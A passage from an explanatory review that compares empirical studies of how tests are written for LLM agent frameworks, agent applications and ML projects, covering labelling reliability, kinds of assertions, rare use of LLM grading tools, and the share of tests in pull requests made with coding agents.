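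The 5% figure depends on how the researchers labelled the tests. In one of their examples, an agent receives a job description and retrieves a suitable CV, and a second language model grades whether the answer names the right company and no other. The test passes if the grade reaches 0.7. This checks the model's behaviour and also exercises the prompt. But each test could belong to only one component, and the researchers assigned all tests of this kind to observable properties or to resources such as tools. The 5% therefore covers only tests aimed directly at the model, and the share that check its behaviour is higher.

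The labellers, too, found it difficult to choose the component. In a trial on 15% of the sample, two of them reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.52, which rose to 0.87 after a third person settled the conflicts. Because the researchers report these figures, their labels are easier to judge than those of the earlier study.

They also compare how the tests check results, and take the ML figures from Openja and colleagues:

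| Kind of check | Agent frameworks | Agent applications | ML projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion-based | 81.5% | 72.9% | 24.9% |
| Negative (invalid input) | 27.4% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Membership (a collection contains an item) | 15.9% | 21.6% | 8.8% |
| Value range | 3.5% | 6.0% | 9.2% |
| Mock assertion | 14.5% | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The figures in the first row aren't directly comparable, because "assertion-based" in the earlier study covers only oracle approximation and checks of an object's type, while Hasan and colleagues include ordinary checks that two values are equal. The 24.9% therefore does not mean that three quarters of ML tests lack assertions. The 1.0% for mock assertions is puzzling, because none of the 15 strategies in the earlier study has that name. Negative testing offers the best comparison, because the newer study uses the earlier one's definition. The share of negative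 testing is close to a quarter in all three groups.

The studies agree most clearly that techniques from research are slow to reach practice. Hasan and colleagues found no metamorphic or differential testing in agent projects. Only 1.1% of application tests, and none of the framework tests, used DeepEval, a tool for having one language model grade another's output. Fewer than 1% of tests set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero or close to it.

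The researchers suggest that developers may not know these techniques or may find them hard to learn. They also point to cost, citing a 2025 benchmark in which grading with a top model cost nearly $79 per 1,000 evaluations, whereas an ordinary unit test runs in milliseconds. They also say developers prefer to test what they can control and observe, which would make uneven testing partly a reasonable response to limited resources. Their study, like the earlier one, covers only test files.

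Coding agents now write many tests. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) found tests in 42.9% of 6,582 pull requests that people made with such agents and in 40.0% of 3,122 made mainly by people. Test code made up 33% of the changed lines in the first group and 19% in the second. The sample covers popular software projects of all kinds, so the figures may differ for ML projects.
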